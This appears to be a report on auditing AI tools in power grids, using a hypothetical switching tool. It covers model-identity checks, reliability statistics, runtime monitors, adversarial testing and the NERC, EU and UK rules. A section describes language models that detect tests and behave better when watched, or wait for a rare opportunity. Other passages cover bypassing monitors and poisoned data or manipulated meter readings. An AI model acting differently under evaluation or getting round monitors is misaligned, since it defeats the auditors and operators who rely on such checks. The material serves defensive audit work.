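A wide tolerance can hide real changes. For one of their models, Karvonen and colleagues' main test could reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of its answers when both runs used the same hardware and software, but not when they accepted several types of GPU. One common software package produced differences as large as those from a deliberate misconfiguration, and Karvonen and colleagues decided not to count these as normal. In an audit, the auditor should decide which differences count as normal before seeing the results. Deliberate tampering can also go undetected. Liu and Tsai's statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted edit to a compressed model.

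A grid operator has an easier task than a customer of a large cloud service because the operator runs a few known machines and can give the auditor an identical one. If the software is designed to do its calculations in a fixed order, the results should match exactly, so the auditor doesn't need to allow for small differences.

### How many inputs to re-run

Suppose that a different model produced 1 per cent of the tool's outputs, and that re-running any of those cases would reveal it. A randomly chosen case has a 99 per cent chance of being unaffected, so the chance that *n* cases all fail to reveal the substitution is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299, so the auditor needs to re-run about 300 cases for a 95 per cent chance of catching the substitution. The number needed is roughly three divided by the share of affected cases, so a substitution that affects one case in a thousand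 would require about 3,000.

The number of outputs an auditor needs to sample hardly depends on the size of the log. The switching tool produces about 105,000 outputs a year, and a random sample of 300 would work equally well for a log ten times as long. It also works if the affected outputs are bunched together, for example because the wrong model ran for three and a half days, as long as the auditor samples from the whole year. If one server in eight is wrong, as at Knight, and each server handles an equal share of the outputs, a sample of 23 is enough.

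These figures assume that the substitute always gives a visibly different answer, which is unlikely if it is a slightly older version of the same model. If the substitute differs in only one case in twenty, the auditor would need about 6,000 cases to detect the same 1 per cent substitution. For a small model, it may be simpler to re-run all of the year's cases.

The auditor must choose the cases after the operator has finalised the log and can no longer edit it. Otherwise someone could run the declared model afterwards and replace embarrassing entries with its outputs. The operator can prevent this by sending the auditor a hash of each day's log that evening. The auditor should also check for gaps by comparing the number of entries with the number of five-minute intervals in the day.

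### What a matching hash misses

An AI system, especially one built on a language model, can behave differently while its model file stays the same. Suppose the transmission company also uses a language model to answer engineers' questions about safety procedures. The system adds standing instructions, called a prompt, to each question and retrieves passages from the company's manuals. If somebody deletes a line from the prompt or uploads an outdated manual, the system may give dangerous advice even though its parameters still match those the auditor examined.

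The auditor can hash prompts and documents too. Bicakci proposes a signed record for each decision, containing hashes of the original document, the cleaned-up input, the model and its scoring rules, along with the output and the time. This record would let an auditor establish which instructions and manuals the system used for a particular answer, though Bicakci stresses that it would not show that the answer was right.

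Hashes are less useful for data feeds, whose contents are supposed to change. An engineer might replace a meter that reports megawatts with one that reports kilowatts, and every file of the switching tool would still match its recorded hash. The auditor has to record each feed's source, units and normal range, and compare a sample of readings with an independent source. Re-running the logged inputs would not reveal the fault, because the declared model would produce the same wrong output from the same bad data.

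Permissions are usually stored outside the AI system, in the network's list of accounts and access rights. An administrator could therefore let the tool's account operate circuit breakers without changing any of the tool's files. The auditor needs to export that list and compare it with the earlier one.

A model that runs on the vendor's own servers is the hardest to confirm, because the operator has no file to hash and the vendor may update the model without notice. *From Models to Services* (2026) explains that the customer of a closed model can only compare the model's current answers with earlier samples, which can reveal a change but cannot identify the model. Even when the original parameters were available for comparison, one statistical test detected a range of alterations with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that auditors send requests that look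 like ordinary customer requests and then require the vendor to prove that the answers were close enough to those of the declared model, so the method depends on the vendor's cooperation.

The operator can at least send a fixed set of test cases every day and look for changes in the results. Its contract should require the vendor to name each version, give notice before replacing it, and keep the old one available. If the vendor refuses, it can replace the model at any time, and earlier findings about the model's behaviour may no longer apply. For work as sensitive as grid switching, that is a good reason to insist on a copy that runs on the operator's own servers.

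### When a change should trigger a new audit

Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, a finding lapses when the conditions it depends on change. But a full audit after every change would be expensive and could do harm, since operators might put off urgent security updates to avoid it. A better approach is to agree in advance which changes matter and which parts of the audit each one reopens. For the switching tool, the list might look like this:

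| Change or event | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains or replaces the model | All tests of behaviour, before the new version enters service |
| The tool gains permission to send commands, or engineers stop approving each plan | The whole audit, because the old one covered a tool that only made recommendations |
| The operator changes a threshold or a data source | A fixed set of tests, with closer study of any result that differs |
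| The operator moves the same model to new hardware or updates its libraries | A sample of logged inputs, with a new tolerance if necessary |
| New power lines or solar parks produce grid states outside the tested range | Tests of behaviour in those states |
| A hash or a re-run output doesn't match and nobody can explain why | The identity check on every server, while staff work without the tool |

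The operator could install an urgent security update before the auditor checks it, provided that the check takes place within a few days. Some electricity rules already require utilities to record the software on important systems and track changes to it, so the operator may have much of the information the auditor needs.

Small changes can also add up. Twenty adjustments to the alarm threshold, each too minor to need more than a quick test, could leave a tool that warns far too late. The agreement should therefore set a date for the next full audit, even if none of the events that would trigger one earlier has happened. The operator can also save money by describing every change as minor, so the auditor should receive the complete change record and re-examine a random sample of the changes that the operator decided not to report.

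## How can an auditor test a system that must not fail?

Once the auditor knows which version of the switching tool is running, they need to find out how often it gives dangerous advice. The most direct test would be to overload a line on the real grid and carry out the tool's plan. If the plan was wrong, protective equipment would disconnect the line and its power would flow through neighbouring lines, which could then overload too. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before staff notice them.

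A live test of an AI system that picks targets could kill people if the system made a mistake. The test would also lack a real enemy trying to deceive the system. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes operational testing, in which representative users try to accomplish a mission under conditions as close as possible to combat. A dedicated Pentagon office oversees this testing. According to the study, AI models in service will certainly meet conditions their training data didn't include, and will behave in unexpected ways.

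### Substitutes for a live test

The cheapest substitute for testing the live system is to replay past data through a replica of the tool, much as bank validators test a model on past records. The inputs are real and include faulty and missing meter readings. But the data covers few emergencies, and none involving solar parks built since it was recorded. Replay is also unreliable when the tool recommends something the engineers didn't do, because the later measurements show the results of the engineers' choice.

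A simulation can calculate what would have happened instead. Engineers call it a digital twin if they keep updating it with measurements from a particular real system. In the simulation, the auditor can remove any line or double the solar output without risk. However, the simulation may contain errors, which the tool may have learned if the vendor trained it on the same simulation. If both have the same wrong limit for a line, the tool will pass the test and overload the real line. The auditor should first check that the simulation can reproduce past events that its builders didn't use to adjust it.

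Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real equipment, such as controllers, to a simulated grid. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, used this method to test an AI system for controlling grid voltage. One of its researchers told Sandia Lab News that simulations don't really capture communication problems. With real hardware, the team could see how the controller performed when messages arrived late or data links slowed. The team then moved to two field sites in Texas. An auditor could use such a rig to check whether the switching tool's plans arrive too late to use or rely on measurements that are ten minutes old.

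Some laboratories can also test on a small real grid. T&D World's *Advancing Energy Management with ORNL's Grid Research Innovation and Development Center* describes a part of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's campus network that staff can disconnect from the rest. It has real loads and energy storage, and its technical lead says that laboratory emulation can always overlook something. A test grid's lines and customers still differ from those on the transmission company's own grid.

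The company can also run the tool beside its engineers without showing them its advice. The tool receives live measurements and records its plans. The National Academies describe self-driving systems that save data when the AI and the human driver disagree. The company could likewise save cases where the tool and the engineers disagree, and ask experienced staff to judge each one. This is safe as long as the tool cannot send commands, but a year may pass without a serious overload to test it on. The test also gives no evidence about how engineers would respond to the advice.

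Eventually the engineers have to start using the tool. In a staged release, the company might begin with a few substations in mild weather, allow only plans with one or two switching actions, and expand if results are good. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds at which they will return to a system without AI. The auditor should check that the company wrote down its conditions for each stage in advance and has practised switching back. Staged release limits the damage from a failure, but good results from a few substations in mild weather are weak evidence about the whole grid in a winter storm.

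### Sandia's test environment for energy AI

Few utilities could build all these facilities themselves. Huffman (2025) reports in *TAIGR* that many vendors acknowledged having no systematic way to evaluate the risks of AI tools for the grid when Idaho National Laboratory brought utilities, vendors and regulators together in 2025. The laboratory has a full-scale test grid that can run at up to 138 kilovolts, and it plans to develop test procedures with the industry.

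Sandia National Laboratories is building a test environment called STAISYS (Scaled Testing for AI Systems). According to Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, researchers will put AI into emulated energy systems and simulate attacks on them. They plan to run experiments at scale and estimate the effects of each type of attack and the uncertainty of those estimates. Auditors could use these estimates, but Sandia doesn't appear to have published any STAISYS test results yet.

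Another Sandia project, C2E2, uses language models to prepare data for a system that detects and locates attacks on the grid. Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* (2026) reports 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent after two months of manual data preparation. That figure covers one detection tool and is weak evidence about AI in energy systems generally. The team has not yet tested the system with a utility and is still working on hallucinations, in which the language model invents data and could cause a false alarm or a missed attack. An auditor would also ask for separate figures on false alarms and missed attacks.

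### What a clean run of tests proves

An auditor can also use the arithmetic for re-running logged outputs to put an upper limit on the tool's failure rate. If the tool fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if all *n* tests pass, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the auditor would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

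| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one trial every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 3.5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 10 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.9 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 28,500 years |

A thousand clean trials are compatible with a rate of one dangerous plan in every 333. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the switching tool would give dangerous advice about once a year. The auditor could collect 300,000 trials much faster on a replica than in live use, taking three and a half days at one second per case.

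One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor would need about 470,000 trials with only that failure to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. If the vendor corrects the fault, the correction may introduce a worse one. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) therefore recommends treating a corrected program as a new one and counting only the trials since the last correction. A vendor that retrains its model after every failure may have only a few thousand trials that count, even if it has run millions.

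### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Some systems need to be far more reliable than 1 failure in 100,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the system's reliability.

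Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways to avoid the wait. The first is to plot how a program's failure rate falls as engineers remove faults, and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The second way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that a mistake in one version does not make the whole system fail. If the versions fail independently, the calculated failure rate is tiny, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low rates.

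Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.3 years. The switching tool receives an input every five minutes, so by the same formula it would need about 380 years. They add that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

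Testing can support more modest claims. Littlewood's example is the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and about 3,000 independent trials without a failure would be enough to support that figure. An auditor should therefore ask how reliable the AI component needs to be, given the other protections around it.

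### Similar trials and changed conditions

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, but grid states five minutes apart are not. In an extreme case, the states within each six-hour period might be so similar that the tool handled either all or none of them correctly. A year of 105,000 outputs would then amount to 1,460 independent trials. The upper bound would be 0.2 per cent, about 70 times what the auditor would get by counting every output as a separate trial.

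Failures can cluster for other reasons. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that inputs that cause failures are often close together, so a system that meets one is likely to meet more. An initial failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. In some of the cases they analyse, a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with a few, because an auditor would see a perfect record both from a very reliable system and from trials so alike that they nearly always succeed together.

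The auditor can make the trials more independent by spacing the samples out and counting separate events, such as storms and equipment failures, instead of individual readings. This leaves fewer trials, so the bound is weaker but more reliable.

A change in conditions can undermine the result even more. Littlewood warns that the usual statistical methods cannot predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Suppose 300,000 trials without a failure have shown a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, and new solar parks then produce unfamiliar grid states 1 per cent of the time. If the tool fails in a tenth of those states, its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the bound, and more tests on the old data would not reveal this.

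### A monitor that limits what the tool can do

The main reply to Butler and Finelli is to stop relying on the AI component for safety. In runtime assurance, a simple, separately verified monitor checks each action the AI component proposes and blocks any that could be unsafe. The AI component can then fail fairly often without causing harm, as long as the monitor works.

Gaining confidence in a monitor is easier because engineers can keep it simple. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematically proving a program correct is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) suggests that millions of tests are feasible for many small embedded programs, and discusses monitoring software that puts a system into a safe state under certain conditions. Few people would attempt such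 a proof, or millions of tests, with a large learned model.

In the control room, the monitor would sit between the switching tool and the engineers' screen:

1. It checks that the measurements are recent and that the plan uses only switches on an approved list.
2. It calculates the flow on every line after each switching action, because a plan can end safely but overload a line on the way.
3. It repeats the calculation for every N-1 case.
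4. If every result is within limits, it passes the plan to the screen. Otherwise it withholds the plan and records the reason, and the engineers use their ordinary methods.

The auditor would send known dangerous plans to the monitor, including some only just over the limit, and check that it blocks them all. The auditor would also stop the monitor during a test. If plans still reach the screen, the tool can bypass the monitor.

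Suppose the tool proposes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 times and the monitor misses one dangerous plan in 1,000. Together they would let through about one dangerous plan per million proposals, and the auditor could test each rate with about 3,000 trials rather than the combination with 3 million. But this again assumes that the two fail independently. If both use the same outdated grid map, the monitor will miss dangerous plans that the tool proposes because of the map's errors. The monitor should therefore have its own map and, where possible, separate measurements.

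The monitor also cannot check a plan that the tool never proposes. If the tool fails to predict an overload, the monitor has nothing to block, so the company needs a separate overload alarm. Needless blocks are a problem too. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* points out that a safety argument must consider what happens when the software intervenes without cause. If the monitor rejected half of all good plans, engineers would soon be tempted to bypass it.

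Runtime assurance works best when engineers can define danger precisely and have a safe alternative. The switching tool meets both conditions most of the time, since line limits are numbers and engineers can manage without the tool. A monitor on an armed drone could enforce a geographical boundary or a time limit, but it could not use a simple rule to decide whether a blurred shape is a tank or a tractor, so it would offer little protection against an attack on the wrong object inside the boundary.

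### Adversarial testing

Random tests estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. An attacker looks for the rare input that makes it fail, so the auditor has to look for it too. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend regular tests of this kind, and mention manipulated inputs and poisoned training data among the threats to consider.

To test the switching tool, the auditor might alter a few meter readings on the replica while keeping each within its normal range. The C2E2 team found such attacks difficult to detect because sophisticated threats kept appearing within normal ranges. The auditor would record how many meters an attacker must control to make the tool produce a dangerous plan, and whether the monitor stops that plan. If one meter is enough, the company should protect it or stop relying on it.

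The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a test environment for language models and AI agents in energy systems. Stormbreaker can make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. It can also change one part of a system at a time, such as the instructions or the available software tools, and measure the effect. The department argues that the usual practice of comparing models on a fixed set of problems can miss how a system will perform in a changing setting. An auditor could apply the method of increasing difficulty to the switching tool by removing lines one after another, and report how far conditions can worsen before the tool's advice becomes dangerous.

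The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to these tests, because the auditor chooses the inputs deliberately. A team that fails in 1,000 attacks hasn't shown that fewer than 0.3 per cent of attacks would work, since a better team might succeed on its first attempt. The auditor should report how much time, skill and access the team had.

### Do the engineers catch wrong advice?

The company may argue that its engineers would reject a dangerous plan even if the tool and the monitor both failed. The auditor can test this in a training simulator by mixing wrong plans with good ones. Absurd plans would make the test too easy. Huffman lists plausible but incorrect recommendations among the risks of AI in grid control, and those are the ones engineers are most likely to accept.

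The test has to resemble a normal shift. If one plan in four is wrong, engineers will soon suspect them all, whereas in the control room they might see one wrong plan in a year. The auditor should use long sessions, few wrong plans and the usual interruptions, and should not tell the engineers which sessions contain errors. The same engineers should also work through similar cases without the tool. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely too much on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed, and comparing the engineers' results with and without the tool would show whether this is happening.

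The number of trials will be small, so engineers who catch all 40 wrong plans in a test could still be missing up to about 7 per cent of wrong plans. The auditor should also count the good plans they reject, because an engineer who rejects everything would catch every error. The auditor cannot multiply the engineers' error rate by the tool's to estimate how often both will fail, because a complicated grid state that misleads the tool may also mislead a tired engineer.

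### Models that recognise a test

Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that leading language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Some models mention the possibility of a test in their reasoning, and some follow rules more closely when they do. Good test results may therefore be weak evidence of how these models will behave in service.

How much this matters depends on the model. The switching tool receives only numbers about the grid, and there is no evidence that a small model of this kind can detect that it is being tested. Its vendor could still have built it, deliberately or not, to do better on the standard test grid than on other grids. The risk is greater for an AI agent built on a general-purpose language model, which may recognise a test from invented company names, an implausibly tidy network or a clock that shows the wrong year.

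Auditors can make a test harder to recognise by using real records, realistic faults and the normal software. They can also look for references to testing in the model's written reasoning, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Running the system beside the staff is especially useful here because the inputs are the same as in real use. The auditor can compare the system's answers from that run with its answers on the replica, and investigate if the system is more cautious on the replica.

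None of these methods can rule out a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity arises. For an agent with access to a control network, the auditor should therefore give more weight to limits that work however the model behaves, such as a monitor and an account without permission to operate breakers.

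## How are AI systems in power grids checked?

Neither North American grid standards nor the European Union's AI Act requires an outside body to run such tests on the switching tool before engineers use it. Auditors regularly visit North American grid companies, but mainly to check security and operating procedures. The AI Act will cover some grid tools from December 2027, but suppliers will assess their own tools.

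### What AI does in grids today

CISA and ASD's ACSC list uses of AI by how close they are to the equipment. Some modern controllers run small models that detect local faults, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Further from the equipment, models look for early signs of failure, predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to staff. Large language models mostly work in business offices, sometimes on data exported from the control network. The list includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common each is.

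ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes similar uses at the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid. ERCOT links machine learning to more accurate forecasts and writes that decision support systems "can assist" its operators with real-time recommendations, but this wording does not establish that its control room relies on one. Some AI systems, such as Swissgrid's tool for activating reserve power, already act without approval for each action, but most documented uses are forecasts, alerts and advice.

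A model can affect the grid without controlling any equipment. If a model's forecast of evening demand is 5 per cent too low, staff may schedule too few power stations. An auditor should therefore ask how people use a model's output as well as what equipment the model can control.

### How a North American grid audit works

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. NERC delegates most audits to six regional bodies, which neither build nor run the systems they examine. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cyber and physical security.

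A company first sorts its systems by how much harm their failure or misuse could do to the grid. Large control centres usually have high- or medium-impact systems, which must meet most of the CIP requirements. Low-impact systems have far fewer to meet. An audit then goes roughly as follows:

1. The regional body decides when to visit and which standards to examine. It audits companies that operate transmission grids or balance supply and demand at least once every three years, and others at intervals that depend on their risk. It normally gives about three months' notice.
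2. The company supplies complete lists, for example of every computer in scope, every person with access and every software change. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP May 2026 Update Letter* (2026), from one of the six regional bodies, describes templates for these lists and for the samples that auditors draw from them.
3. The auditors pick items from the lists and ask for the records behind each one. For a software change, they would want to see who approved it and what security checks followed.
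4. They interview staff and may inspect control rooms and substations.
5. They pass possible violations to the regional body's enforcement staff, who decide whether the company broke a requirement and how serious that was.

Sampling is likely to catch a repeated failure but can easily miss a single one. Suppose a company made 400 software changes and failed to approve 40 of them. An auditor who samples 30 changes has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that wasn't approved. If only one change lacked approval, the chance falls to 7.5 per cent, even if that change installed a faulty model.

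NERC grades violations by risk and severity. Each requirement has a risk factor (lower, medium or high) based on the harm that breaking it could do, and each violation has a severity level (from lower to severe) based on how far the company fell short. Enforcement staff use both to set a range for the fine, then adjust the fine for matters such as how long the violation lasted and whether the company reported it.

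Minor violations usually end without a fine if the company fixes the problem. For serious ones, the maximum fine in the United States is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million settlement for 127 security violations. FERC can review each penalty before it takes effect.

### Which standards reach an AI tool

Tom Alrich, who writes about NERC's CIP standards, observes in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important, and that they don't mention it. Whether they cover a tool depends largely on a 15-minute test. A computer is in scope if its loss, failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes of when it was needed. Alrich argues that a language model that only advises an authorised person doesn't meet this test, so none of the CIP requirements apply to it.

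That conclusion is doubtful for the switching tool, which produces plans every five minutes. An engineer who accepted a bad plan could overload a line well within 15 minutes. Engineers would have little reason to buy the tool if they didn't act on its advice, which weakens any argument by the company that the engineer's decision causes the harm. If the tool shares a protected network with the control system, many of the same requirements apply to it whether or not it meets the 15-minute test.

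If the tool is in scope, these are the standards that bear on it most directly:

| Standard | What the company must show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-010, configuration changes | It records software versions, network ports and security patches, and approves changes to them | Staff treat a retrained model as data rather than software, so nobody records the change |
| CIP-013, supply chain | It has a plan for managing security risks when it buys systems, and follows it | The vendor breaks its promises or trains the model badly |
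| CIP-015, network monitoring | It monitors traffic inside its protected networks and evaluates anomalies | Bad advice arrives over a normal connection |
| TOP-010, an operating standard | It has a procedure for judging the quality of the data and analysis behind its real-time assessments of the grid | The procedure doesn't cover the tool's recommendations |

A company could meet all four standards while using a tool that gives poor advice. For example, the vendor might retrain the model and the new version might give worse advice during winter storms. The company checks that the files came from the vendor, approves the change, records the new version and finds nothing odd in the network traffic. A CIP auditor would have no violation to report. TOP-010 comes closest to covering the quality of advice, but its auditors look at the company's procedure and don't run the model.

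### NERC's plans for the standards

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) examines whether the CIP standards still give enough protection as the grid changes. NERC staff began with a list of 34 risks, including an attack on AI tools. In their example, someone corrupts the training data of a system that manages voltage on its own. The system then makes several transformers adjust back and forth until the grid becomes unstable and some customers lose power.

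None of the roadmap's recommendations is specific to AI. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a July 2026 presentation on the roadmap's progress, lists attacks on AI tools 18th of 21 risks in NERC's survey of the industry, well behind supply chain attacks, ransomware and insiders. That ranking is weak evidence that the risk is small, because the survey had only 88 responses, and 43 of them indicated fatigue with the number of risks. The ranking also covers only attacks on AI tools, so it doesn't measure the risk that they give bad advice without being attacked.

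Several of the planned changes would still affect AI tools. NERC wants multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems, which would make a stolen vendor password less useful. It also plans guidance on checking suppliers' claims about their own security. FERC has separately ordered NERC to strengthen its supply chain standards within 18 months of the order taking effect, or by about May 2027.

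Cloud services may matter more, because vendors often run AI models on their own or rented servers. The roadmap moved NERC's project on cloud services from medium to high priority, and Buchanan reported that companies could comment informally until 21 August. According to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), NERC is exploring a "100-series" of standards that would run parallel to the existing ones and be more flexible for cloud and third-party systems. The law firm thinks this could affect audits and vendor contracts. In March, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) also approved 11 revised CIP standards that make it easier to run several virtual computers on one physical machine.

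The roadmap also found that the strongest CIP protections cover a shrinking share of the grid's equipment. Most operational technology now belongs to low-impact systems or falls outside the standards. A solar operator that installs AI controllers at a hundred small sites may therefore face much lighter checks than a control centre with one advisory tool, even though a fault shared by all the controllers could have a large combined effect.

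### Does the company have to explain the model's decisions?

Eric Swidey, whose company sells AI decision frameworks to regulated businesses, argues in the trade publication Utility Dive that AI tools cannot satisfy a NERC auditor. His example is a tool that sorts security alerts for CIP-015, which requires network monitoring by October 2028. The monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day, and the AI tool passes 500 of them to staff. If an auditor asks why the tool dismissed one of the other 9,500, Swidey writes, "the model determined it" is not documentation. By the time of the audit, the vendor may have retrained the model three times, and an explanation produced afterwards may not reflect how the original model reached its decision.

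Alrich argues that large language models are too complex for anyone to understand, so nobody can definitively audit or fix them, and that they should never control equipment on the high-voltage grid.

Under CIP-015, a company has to show that it has a sound process for detecting and evaluating unusual activity and follows it. FERC describes the standards as results-based and says they leave the choice of technology and method to the company. They don't require the company to explain each decision in terms of a model's inner workings. An ordinary alarm with a fixed threshold also dismisses thousands of events without a written reason for each.

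Complete logs and old model versions would let an auditor re-run a disputed decision, as with the switching tool. The company would also record the rule that decides which events go to staff, and analysts would check a random sample of the events the tool dismissed. If they review 300 of the 9,500 dismissed in one day and find no real threat, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the tool missed fewer than about 95 threats that day, which is a weak result. If they review 300 a day for 30 days and still find none, the limit falls to about three a day, provided that the tool and the traffic stay much the same and the analysts recognise any threat in the sample.

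Swidey is right that companies need records from the time of the decision, and he sensibly advises storing them where nobody can alter them. He is less convincing when he treats a missing explanation as a violation. He also gives no source for his claim that penalties for CIP violations "routinely" reach seven figures, and most minor violations end without a fine.

Explanations still help engineers to judge a plan and investigators to find a fault. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that difficulty tracing AI decisions can complicate regulatory audits, but they consider it unresolved whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology. Alrich's demand for certainty is too strict for advisory tools, since no engineer or piece of equipment on the grid meets it. The demand is more reasonable when a model can open a breaker itself, which is also when the case for an independent monitor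 is strongest.

### What the nine-agency guidance asks for

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology. It is voluntary, but it covers AI more directly than the NERC standards do.

The agencies first ask operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job instead of AI. They also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because of hallucinations.

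Operators should log the AI system's inputs and outputs with the time of each. The AI should have its own identity in the logs, so an auditor can tell its actions from those of staff and other machines. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI system.

The agencies also want vendors to tell customers if they discover that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, which goes beyond the usual notices about security flaws. A vendor of the switching tool would have to warn every customer if it found that the model recommended overloads in some grid states, even if no attacker could exploit the fault. Operators should also ask for a list of the product's software components, the ability to switch off AI features, and a version that works without a constant connection to the vendor's servers.

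An auditor can check some of this advice directly, for example by looking in the contract for the vendor's duty to give notice, but other parts need a measurable threshold first. In the guidance's fictional assessment of a system that predicts generator failures, the system must give 30 days' warning, use no more than 80 per cent of the network's capacity and reduce downtime by 25 per cent, all of which an auditor could measure. The assessment also says that false alarms should be "rare", which the operator would have to define before anyone could audit it.

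The agencies recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving the system a permanent route back in, which protects the equipment from an attacker who takes over the AI. This design could also make a NERC audit less likely, because a switching tool on a separate network might fall outside the CIP standards if the company also argues that the tool's advice fails the 15-minute test. The design is still worth having, and an audit outside the CIP standards could cover what the NERC auditor leaves out.

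### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The same applies to safety components in water, gas and heating supply, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act's introductory text excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so a tool that sorts security alerts would probably not count.

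The switching tool is harder to classify. The company uses it to relieve overloads, and bad advice could contribute to a blackout, which supports treating it as high-risk. Its vendor could argue that it only helps engineers use the grid efficiently, and that separate protective equipment prevents damage. The Act exempts some systems in the listed fields from high-risk status, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk, but a tool that chooses the plans an engineer sees would probably not qualify.

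A high-risk system has to meet requirements on risk management, training data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security. Under Article 43, providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure assess themselves through "internal control", without an outside certification body. The provider, usually the vendor, checks three things:

1. Its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
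2. The technical documentation shows that the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. The way it designed the system and plans to monitor it in use matches that documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. This is a first-party check, even though the law requires it. EU lawmakers initially limited outside assessment partly because certifiers had little experience with such systems. That concern is reasonable, but limiting outside assessment leaves the provider to judge its own work.

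National authorities can examine the system later and demand its documentation, its training and testing data and, in some circumstances, its source code. The provider must repeat its assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

The grid company must also follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it kept them only for the minimum period, half the year's logs would be gone by the time of an annual audit.

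These rules apply from 2 December 2027, after the EU postponed them from August 2026. Until then, a European grid company that wants comparable evidence has to ask for it in the purchase contract.

### British plans for independent assurance

Britain has no equivalent law for AI in the grid, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, has issued guidance on AI rather than new rules. The government is instead trying to improve the supply of competent auditors. According to techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, the government's 2025 roadmap found that the quality of assurance companies' services was unclear. The government planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need, and requirements for the information they should receive. Certification would follow,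 probably starting with AI auditors.

BCS, the professional body for IT, now chairs the consortium, and the National Physical Laboratory has opened a centre for AI measurement. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* reports strong demand for independent checks in safety-critical fields, but concludes that there is not yet a profession that can provide them credibly. techUK represents technology companies, some of which sell these checks, so it has an interest in reporting strong demand. Its conclusion about the profession is more persuasive because it goes against that interest.

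In its paper on critical infrastructure, techUK wants existing regulators in each sector to oversee AI. It welcomes the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but argues that AI rules do not belong in it. It asks regulators to publish shared expectations and develop criteria for when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards. It would also add AI to existing incident reports rather than create a new reporting system.

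techUK also suggests that suppliers reuse assurance evidence with several customers, much like a shared audit of the switching tool's model. Such evidence could not cover the tool's permissions, local settings and control room procedures, which differ at every company.

### An audit plan for the switching tool

An auditor of the transmission company's tool could start with the records that the company already keeps for its regulators, then add the tests that no regulator requires. The company and the auditor would agree on the requirements in writing before any testing. A plan might look like this:

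| Step | Records to start from | What the auditor adds | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control | Access lists and network diagrams | Traces every route from the tool to a breaker and tries to use each one on a replica | No command can reach a breaker without an engineer's action |
| 2. Identity | Software baseline and change approvals | Compares file hashes on every server, including the model's parameters and thresholds | Every file matches the examined version or has an approved change |
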